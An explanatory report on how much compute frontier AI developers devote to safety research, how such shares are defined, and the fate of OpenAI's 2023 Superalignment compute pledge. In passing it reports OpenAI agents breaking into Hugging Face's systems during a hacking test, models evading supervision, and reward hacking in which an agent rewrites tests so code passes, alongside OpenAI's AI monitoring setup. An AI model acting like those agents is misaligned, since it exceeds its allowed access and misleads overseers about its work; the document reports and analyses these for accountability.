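# How much compute frontier AI developers give to safety research, and whether that share would limit automated alignment work

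## Where a frontier developer's compute goes

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Their work depends on compute, the computing power of specialised chips in large data centres. Developers use these chips to train a model, adjusting its internal numbers over very large amounts of data. They also use them to run the finished model each time somebody asks it a question. Running a trained model is called inference.

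Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a developer's compute into three uses. Serving customers means running finished models for people who pay to use them. Capability research makes models stronger by training new ones and experimenting with better ways to build them. Safety research aims at knowledge that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. All three draw on the same chips, so chip time used for safety research neither earns revenue nor advances the next model. For most purposes, a developer can move chips from one use to another, so it has to decide how many each use gets. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. But Anthropic also warns investors that if its needs change, it may end up with leased or dedicated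 hardware that suits them poorly.

### Why developers ration it

A developer that runs short of compute can't quickly buy more. In the interview behind Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*, Pichai traced Google's present capacity to decisions he made in 2024, and said that finding room for a new commercial customer in 2027 would be "incredibly difficult". He also said that Google's cloud business gives up short-term revenue so that frontier AI development gets the compute it needs.

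Anthropic is in much the same position. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and says that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute it has. By its first amendment to the filing in November, it had signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported. Only $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), so most of the money is for compute in later years and won't ease this year's shortage.

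Developers can buy compute at short notice, but it costs well above the long-term rate. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to such purchases. CNN Chile also cites $2 billion of non-cash charges from a donation programme. Either item alone was larger than the loss, so compute was not the only cause. Still, spending $5 billion in one quarter at those rates suggests that Anthropic badly wanted more chips.

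*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Compute supply is tight across the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent during the year.

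High rents also make it clear how much income a developer gives up by keeping chips for itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported that Elon Musk had warned SpaceX engineers that they could be fired for wasting chips, because two rivals, Anthropic and Google, were paying billions to rent that capacity. At a developer with chips to spare, a safety team's experiments would likewise cost whatever an outside tenant would have paid for the chips.

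### How much compute the developers have

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the total compute of the five American developers that have the most. These developers use chips of different makes and generations, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives every fleet in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power on paper. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. The measure covers only capacity, so an idle chip counts as much as one that runs all day.

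The estimates for December 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published that September. They cover everything a developer uses for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips. (OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.)

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
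| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million H100e could do dozens of training runs at once, each as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

The intervals matter as much as the medians. DeepMind's is so wide because Google owns far more compute than its AI laboratory uses and doesn't publish how it divides that compute between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's estimate is more reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI converts that power into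 a number of chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time and the electricity each type draws. Anthropic's estimate relies on a leaked memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widened the interval because a competitor's guess is weak evidence.

On these numbers, OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It rose roughly fourfold each year and seventeenfold over the two years. OpenAI's power supply only tripled each year, and better chips account for the rest of the growth. The exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI also ran a second model, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, and got nearly the same total for the end of 2025 (1.64 million) but a higher one for the end of 2024 (506,000). Those totals imply that compute grew a little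 over threefold in 2025.

### The split between research and customers

No developer regularly publishes how many chips it uses for each kind of work. The best public figures on the split measure spending, which doesn't convert neatly into chips. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, yet by Epoch AI's medians it ended the year with about 68 percent as many H100e. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which would raise its December chip count more than its annual spending. It also uses many chips from Amazon and Google that probably cost less than Nvidia's. A share of spending is still a reasonable guide to a share of chips within one company, where all the teams draw on the same fleet, but spending is a poor guide to how many chips one company has relative to another.

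According to Epoch AI's analysis of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced finished models. Research compute grew even as its share fell, because half of OpenAI's chip fleet at the end of 2025 was more than twice the size of its entire fleet a year earlier.

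Epoch AI estimates from press reports that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's $6.8 billion in compute spending in 2025. The reports gave $4.1 billion for training models, revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent, which means that serving customers took 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls the estimate somewhat speculative, but the registration statement has since supported it fairly well, putting paying customers at no more than 38 percent of compute spending in 2025, close to the 40 percent that the press reports imply.

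Their share then fell further, to at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware worked out the division for that half-year and for the same months of 2025, partly by its own estimates:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
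| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Spending on compute to serve customers rose about 2.3-fold while revenue rose fourteenfold. Spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold and accounted for some 70 percent of the total increase. This is partly because Claude became cheaper to run. But Anthropic also says that customers wanted more than it could supply, so it chose to prioritize research and internal work, which still get two thirds of its compute spending, much as Google has.

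Not all of the compute outside the paying customers' share goes to research. On these figures, serving free users may account for up to 7 percent of the bill. Internal use is harder to classify. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express. Inference of this kind counts as capability research when Claude is writing code for the next training run, and as safety research when the code is for a study of why models deceive their users. The published accounts don't separate the two.

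Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job on their chips. Their scheme puts internal inference in a separate category from research, inference for outsiders and monitoring. Their example of a public disclosure assigns 66 percent of all compute to capability research, but this figure is an illustration, not a measurement.

Models that run on a partner's machines also make developers' compute totals harder to compare. Microsoft has offered OpenAI's models through its own cloud, on chips that could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and Epoch AI's total probably leaves them out. Anthropic pays for the compute behind the equivalent services at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its total includes that compute, which made up roughly 10 percent of it in 2025. A developer may be unable to move a partner's chips to other work,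 so a total that includes them may overstate what it could give to research.

### Safety research and the AI agents that may do it

Safety research is part of the research and internal spending, but neither the registration statement's broad categories nor Epoch AI's estimates separate it from capability research. Alignment research is the part of safety research that aims to make models pursue what their developers intend. The worry behind it, as Gan describes it, is that as models grow stronger, they become more likely to pursue unintended goals and harder to control.

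People have done most of this work so far, with AI systems as assistants. In automated alignment research, AI agents would propose experiments, run them and interpret the results with little human help. Developers would need compute both to run these agents and to train and test the models the agents study. This compute would come from the same pool that developers use to serve customers and build their next models.

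A safety team's share of compute can fall while the amount it receives rises. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so a team with a constant 5 percent share has twice as much compute after half a year. A team whose share drops from 5 to 3 percent over the same period still has 20 percent more compute than it started with, while capability research has twice as much if its share stays constant. Much of the disagreement over percentages is about whether safety work needs a certain amount of compute or needs to keep pace with capability research.

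Published figures for safety's share of compute vary widely. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to alignment. Anthropic calculated that safety used about 6 percent of its own research compute in one week of 2026. It is unclear how much developers actually give to safety research, and whether a larger share would help much once AI agents do most of that research.

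## What counts as compute for safety research

The safety share is the compute a developer uses for safety research divided by some total. Developers and reporters differ in what they count in both numbers. For example, OpenAI's 20 percent from 2023 and Anthropic's 6 percent from 2026 refer to different totals, so they don't show that OpenAI promised three times what Anthropic delivers.

### The work that counts

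The narrowest count includes only work meant to produce knowledge, such as training a small model to deceive its users and then checking whether a detection method catches it. A broader count adds safety training for products, pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring of AI agents at work. These can all make a model safer, but they mostly apply existing methods. A developer could devote far more compute to them and still learn little about how to align a stronger model, so the narrow count is the better measure of alignment research.

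Safety training is the hardest of these to measure because much of it happens in the same runs that make models more capable. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now applies its alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI is improving the reward models that score those attempts, training models to be more honest about what they did, and covering more of the ways they could damage outside systems. Suppose such a run uses 50,000 H100e and a tenth of its tasks teach honesty. The developer could count 5,000 H100e as safety compute, or none, since it never ran a separate safety job.

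A safety team's compute allocation leaves out safety work done elsewhere in the company, such as honesty tasks run by the team that trains the product or safety studies by other researchers. A company-wide figure can include this work, but only if someone labels the jobs as safety work. A team may also use less than its allocation, because its chips can be reassigned to a more urgent job or sit idle while the researchers write code.

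### The total and the unit

If a developer has 1,000,000 H100e, uses half of them for research, and uses 30,000 of those for safety, then safety research gets 3 percent of all compute and 6 percent of research compute. Both figures are correct, but the first is a share of everything the company uses its chips for, including serving customers, while the second excludes the chips that serve customers.

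"Research compute" can mean compute for capability research alone or for capability and safety research together. Gan starts his model by assuming that 50 percent of all compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Safety research then gets about 9 percent of research compute, counting both kinds of research. Gan cites Anthropic's 6 percent as a point of reference, but 6 percent of research compute in his model would be only 3.3 percent of all compute, less than the 5 percent he assumes.

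A third possible total is secured compute, which includes capacity that a developer has contracted for but can't use yet. That capacity can make up most of the total. Less than 8 percent of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments falls due within a year, so a percentage of its secured compute would refer largely to chips that will run years from now.

The safety share also depends on the unit of measurement. If the safety researchers in the example keep their chips busy half the time, while the whole fleet is busy three quarters of the time, they have 3 percent of the chips but use only 2 percent of the chip-hours. Counting chips would also overstate the safety share if safety researchers got the older ones. If the share is measured in money, it depends on the price the developer charges its own teams. A company that rents some chips at short notice, well above its long-term rate, could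 charge the safety team the average price or the price of the last chip it rented.

### A fixed amount or a percentage of each year's use

A percentage of compute can refer to a stock (a fixed amount promised once) or a flow (a part of whatever the developer uses each year). In 2023, OpenAI pledged a stock, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

Suppose the developer in the example made such a promise when it had 150,000 H100e. It would have to give safety research 30,000 H100e, the amount it gives today. The developer could truthfully say it had kept a promise of 20 percent, although safety research now gets 3 percent of its compute. At fourfold growth a year, a fleet grows from 150,000 to 1,000,000 H100e in about 16 months. If the developer had instead promised 20 percent of each year's compute, it would have to give safety research 200,000 H100e today.

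A fixed amount of compute is also ambiguous unless it is clear how long the chips will be in use. "30,000 H100e over four years" could mean that safety researchers have 30,000 chips for all four years, or 120,000 chip-years. It could also mean 30,000 chip-years in total, an average of 7,500 chips at a time. The developer might leave most of that use to the last year, when 30,000 chips would be a very small part of its fleet.

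### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI published another figure of 20 percent, this one for the compute it uses to monitor its AI systems. Some readers confused it with the share of compute that goes to safety. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then had AI systems check much more of what its other AI systems do. It says the monitoring overhead is "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and varies substantially between workloads. Part of the overhead comes from detectors that inspect the model at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute, so a workload that sets off many alarms presumably takes more compute to monitor.

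The percentage applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. At the time, OpenAI monitored training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by Astra, a stronger, then-unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't say how much of its total compute the monitored inference accounts for.

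eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* nevertheless wrote of "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". The Spanish technology site Xataka got it right: OpenAI was not claiming to give 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. Simple arithmetic rules out the larger reading at this rate. Even if a developer did nothing but run agents and monitor them, every 100 chips running agents would need 20 more for monitoring, and those 20 would be a sixth of the 120. A real developer also serves customers and runs jobs that it doesn't monitor in this way, so the true fraction must be smaller.

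Suppose the developer in the example also runs agents on 200,000 H100e and monitors all of them at an overhead of 20 percent, or 40,000 H100e. Adding the 30,000 H100e for safety research brings the total to 70,000, which is 7 percent of all compute. If the developer classifies monitoring as research, it can report the same total as 14 percent of research compute. OpenAI may classify it this way, since The Next Web reports that a spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for it.

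The broad count rises with the number of agents, whatever they are doing. If the developer doubled the compute for its agents to 400,000 H100e, with most of them building the next model, monitoring would take 80,000 H100e and the broad count would reach 11 percent of all compute, even if the developer ran no additional safety experiments. Monitoring is better treated as part of the compute used to run agents. The job log that Dean and Larsen propose does this by giving monitoring its own category.

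### Telling safety research from capability research

Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer's job is training a model or running one. The job's purpose is much harder to establish, and many jobs have more than one.

Research on preventing reward hacking, for example, serves both safety and commercial goals. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing what its developers wanted. In Xataka's illustration, somebody asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. OpenAI lists reward hacking among the misaligned behaviours that create increasingly serious risk as models gain capabilities, so research on preventing it is alignment research. But a customer who pays for working code also wants an agent that doesn't cheat. Many methods of overseeing AI systems also serve both goals. A better way to find mistakes in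 a model's work can catch sabotage, and it can also supply a better reward for training the next product.

Developers can handle such work by setting a rule for how to count it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for the public to track, and gives an internal snapshot. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability compute, and called its safety figures conservative for that reason. The choice of rule can greatly change the safety share. If the developer in the example had another 20,000 H100e of research that served both aims equally, Anthropic's rule would leave safety at 6 percent of research compute. Splitting the work evenly would give 8 percent, and counting all of it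 as safety would give 10 percent.

"Equally" still leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies the labels. Researchers may sincerely believe that their project is mostly about safety, and a colleague on another team may disagree. Gan describes Anthropic's labels as a best effort for a single week. He also quotes Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company says it plans and assesses compute in total "rather than by individual workload". It would be hard to reconstruct a year of labels from accounts kept that way.

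Outsiders have even less information. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimates the safety share of what developers publish. It uses an AI model to estimate, from each publication's title, the probability that the work is about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounds the safety probability to a yes or no and fits a trend for each company. This is a reasonable way to track what companies choose to publish, but it counts a paper that took an afternoon on a few chips the same as one that took a month on thousands. The analysis also cautions against comparing DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because listing a paper in an index differs from putting a post on the front page of a company's website.

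Another approach is to ask whether the developer would have run the job even if it cared nothing about safety. It would probably still have worked on reward hacking in a coding product, at least the cruder forms that customers notice, but it probably wouldn't have studied whether a model would hide its aims from its developers. This test gets closer to what people want to know when they ask how much a company gives up for safety, but job logs don't show the answer.

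Gan's model gives some idea of how much the overlap could matter. In it, a regulator sets fixed compute shares before it knows how safety research works. When safety work doesn't also advance capability, the probability of catastrophe in his main case is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than an informed regulator could have achieved. When it does, the gap reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that research eventually frees. The gap is larger because an informed regulator would have required more of this work, which delays new models less and burdens customers less. Knowing in advance whether the overlap exists would close the gap entirely, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't narrow it. These figures depend on an assumed scenario with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and Gan doesn't offer them as forecasts, but they suggest that classifying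 the work correctly could be worth considerable effort.

### Required tests and idle chips

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and laws increasingly affect how they manage these risks. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that relates its safety practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Designing a new test is research because it produces a reusable method. Once a test is required for release, running it on each new model is closer to a routine part of selling the product, so the compute it uses belongs only in a broad count of safety research.

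Monitoring could also become mandatory. In its newsletter *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI called for changing the California law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. If that change were adopted, the share of compute counted as safety under a broad definition would include work that every developer covered by the law must do.

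When a developer pauses training, the idle chips count as compute for safety research only if safety researchers get to use them. In August OpenAI said that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was on hold. It wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic likewise says in its registration statement that it has held back releases so that safety measures could keep pace. Such delays are a sacrifice for safety, but idle chips produce no knowledge. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads to its more secure environments first, which may have let that work restart sooner. It did not say that safety researchers received the chips from the paused runs.

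A pause can also raise the safety share without any change in safety research. If the developer in the example idled half of its capability research compute, or 235,000 H100e, the 30,000 H100e on safety research would go from 6 percent to 11 percent of the research compute in use. The share would fall back when the pause ended.

### What a claim about a safety share must state

News reports can blur these distinctions. Soni reported that safety received 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in a sample week in July, and 12 percent of the compute for research that AI carried out itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", which replaces research compute with all compute and safety research with monitoring. For the developer in the example, 6 percent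 of all compute would be 60,000 H100e, twice what it gives to safety research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) described the 12 percent as the share of research compute used for AI-driven research of any kind, which isn't a safety share. Soni and Ghaffary both connect the 12 percent with safety, so their reading is more likely.

A claim that readers can compare with others has to state:

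- which work it counts, and whether that includes safety training of products, tests before release or monitoring;
- how it treats work that serves both safety and capability, and who decided which jobs those were;
- whether it covers one team or the whole company;
- what the total is: all compute, research compute (with or without safety research) or compute secured by a given date;
- whether it measures chips, chip-hours or money;
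- whether the figure is a promise, an allocation or actual use;
- for a promise, whether it is a fixed amount or a percentage of each year's compute, and how long it lasts;
- for actual use, which dates it covers and whether a pause fell within them;
- whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

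## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent and what came of it

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would work on getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The company promised a fifth of its secured compute to this problem. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that such systems could arrive within the decade and that OpenAI had no solution for controlling one. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years but admitted that they might not succeed.

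Compute was central to Sutskever and Leike's plan. At the time, OpenAI aligned its models by training them towards the answers people preferred. Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail once models did work that people couldn't reliably judge. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. To train it, they would use other AI systems to help assess answers that people found hard to check. They would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. All of this takes compute, but they would probably need the most once they could run many copies of the automated researcher.

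### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the announcement. It first said it was starting the team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same 20 percent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

Both versions include the words "to date", so OpenAI pledged a fixed stock of compute and made no promise about compute it would secure later. It didn't say how large the stock was, or whether alignment researchers would have those chips for the whole four years or get a fixed amount of chip time to use by July 2027.

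OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to the Superalignment team alone, so it is less clear than many readers assumed who would receive it. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem but expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to deploying them. It also described the team's work as additional to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias.

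Others left out much of this when they repeated the pledge. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Without "to date", that could easily be read as including chips OpenAI had yet to buy. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the new team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", which omits the date and gives the whole 20 percent to one team. OpenAI's compute was about to grow very quickly, so readers who didn't see "to date" would have thought the pledge far more generous than it was.

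### What the team received

By May 2024 the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised amount. He relied on about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who told him they feared losing their jobs or their vested shares in the company. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it, although Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the terms. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

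According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI set a compute budget for each team and reassessed it every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. The sources said that Superalignment's regular budget was far below the pledged 20 percent and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn.

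If this account is right, the team had to secure its compute again every three months, even though the pledge covered four years. It also had no agreed amount to hold the company to. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or even 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost no compute in the first year without breaking its pledge.

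In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. But according to one source, the shortage of compute delayed work on its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and Sutskever voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within days after the staff revolted. Sutskever left the board and never resumed his work at the company, though he didn't formally leave until May 2024. Five sources said the team's compute problems got worse after this crisis. One disputed this and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

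The likely reason for the team's compute shortage depends on when it began. The sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If the shortage mainly followed his absence, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise and then lost interest once the pledge's main advocate was gone. If the team was short from the beginning, the company may never have budgeted for the pledge. But all the sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

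Leike confirmed part of this under his own name. After he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In the posts Kahn quotes, Leike gave no percentage and didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge. But he led the team that was supposed to be the company's main bet on the problem, so his complaint is stronger evidence of a shortage than any of the anonymous accounts. The timing he described also fits the accounts of the five sources who said that matters got worse after the board crisis.

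After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike on X and described their approach to safety, which emphasized testing models in development much more than theoretical work to make future models safe. Superalignment had been set up to prepare for systems that didn't exist yet, so if OpenAI now preferred to test its next release, it would also have wanted to spend its safety compute on different work.

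TechCrunch also reported that the promised compute never arrived, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*. TechCrunch's report shouldn't count as fully independent of the earlier one, because the team was small and some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets.

### OpenAI's later account of the promise

In the summer of 2024, five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. According to the copy of the letter from Schatz's office, they asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking, and if not, to state the percentage it was actually dedicating.

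Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators on 31 July. He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. He said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Altman said the same on X at about that time. In answering this question, Kwon did not give the steps or the current percentage the senators had asked for.

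Kwon is right that OpenAI never promised all of the compute to a single team. The announcement said that many teams would contribute, so giving Superalignment less than 20 percent did not by itself break the pledge. The change of purpose is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, and the same announcement listed the safety of current products and the prevention of misuse as separate, existing work. By 2024 the purpose had become AI safety in general. OpenAI could then count a test that checks whether ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, which few people would call research on controlling superintelligence.

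In OpenAI's favour, the original pledge extended to deployment, so some work on current products could qualify. If a team developed a way to oversee very capable systems and tested it on ChatGPT, the compute for that test would arguably count. The sentence that sets aside existing safety work also describes what the new team would do, and doesn't strictly state where the compute could go. But these details are weak support for reading a pledge about superintelligence alignment as covering any safety work at the company.

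Kwon's reply also left the size of the promise easy to misunderstand. He wrote that the pledge applied to compute OpenAI "had secured", from which a careful reader could tell that it covered a fixed amount. But the senators had asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, without a date, and he didn't point out the difference. BNN Bloomberg (2024) then reported that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate "20% of its computing resources" to safety-related research over multiple years. By then OpenAI already had much more compute than when it made the pledge.

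### The New Yorker's figure

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of the investigation, the Superalignment team received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. This is more specific than Kahn's "never close to 20 percent". The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* says the investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

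The summary doesn't cite a particular interview or document for the figure, and it leaves out the dates and the total. One percent of all OpenAI's compute in May 2024 would be more than 1 percent of what the company had at the time of the pledge. Kahn's source had also used "1% or 2%" two years earlier, but only as an example of how OpenAI might spread the promise over four years, and wasn't reporting what the team received. The match may be a coincidence, or the source may have chosen an example close to what the team was getting.

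On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman for deceptive and unfair trade practices. Tokenfeed repeated the figure in a mocking account of the case, writing that OpenAI had allegedly directed 1 to 2 percent of its computing power "toward AI safety". That would be a much more serious charge than the one in the daily.dev summary, because it covers the whole company and so would also count against the broad reading of the pledge that Kwon gave the senators.

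Florida probably had no separate evidence for such a claim. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state's lawyers cite the New Yorker article as the source that exposed Altman's conduct. They claim personal knowledge only of what OpenAI and Altman said in public. They make every other allegation "upon information and belief", which means that they think it is true but can't vouch for it first-hand, and this would include any allegation about OpenAI's internal compute. The Florida case therefore shouldn't count as a second source for the 1 to 2 percent.

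### The Musk trial and California's suit

Another lawsuit put several of the people involved under oath. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. AI safety was only a side issue, and the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to the Associated Press's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). A broken promise about safety compute might have helped Musk argue that OpenAI had neglected its mission, but his lawyers had little room to make the trial about safety.

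Murati could have been a useful witness on the subject, since Kahn's sources said that she had taken part in decisions to refuse the team extra compute. In the testimony that *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports, she instead said that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. This bears on whether Altman's assurances about safety can be trusted, but it doesn't show how many chips the Superalignment team had.

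Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony as limited evidence that the nonprofit supervises the company. Being able to delay a release doesn't give the committee a say in how OpenAI divides its compute among research teams. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict doesn't clear the company of breaking the compute pledge.

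California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. Both articles describe a flawed test environment, poor monitoring and models that evade supervision, but neither mentions the 2023 pledge. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the state was singling out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

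The case could still reveal what came of the pledge, because a state trying to prove that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive has reason to ask what the company did about its most famous one, and a court could order OpenAI to hand over its records. After the attack, OpenAI said that it was "investing significantly more" resources so that it could intervene faster when its models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times. This new pledge includes no percentage, so outsiders will find it even harder to check than the one from 2023.

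### How much compute the pledge amounts to

OpenAI has not said how much compute it had secured in July 2023, so any calculation has to rely on an estimate. Epoch AI's estimate closest to that date is about 103,000 H100e at the end of the year. Twenty percent of that is 20,600 H100e, or more than 800 for each of the roughly 25 people on the team when OpenAI disbanded it. Based on Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-4, 20,600 H100e might be enough for about one training run of GPT-4's size.

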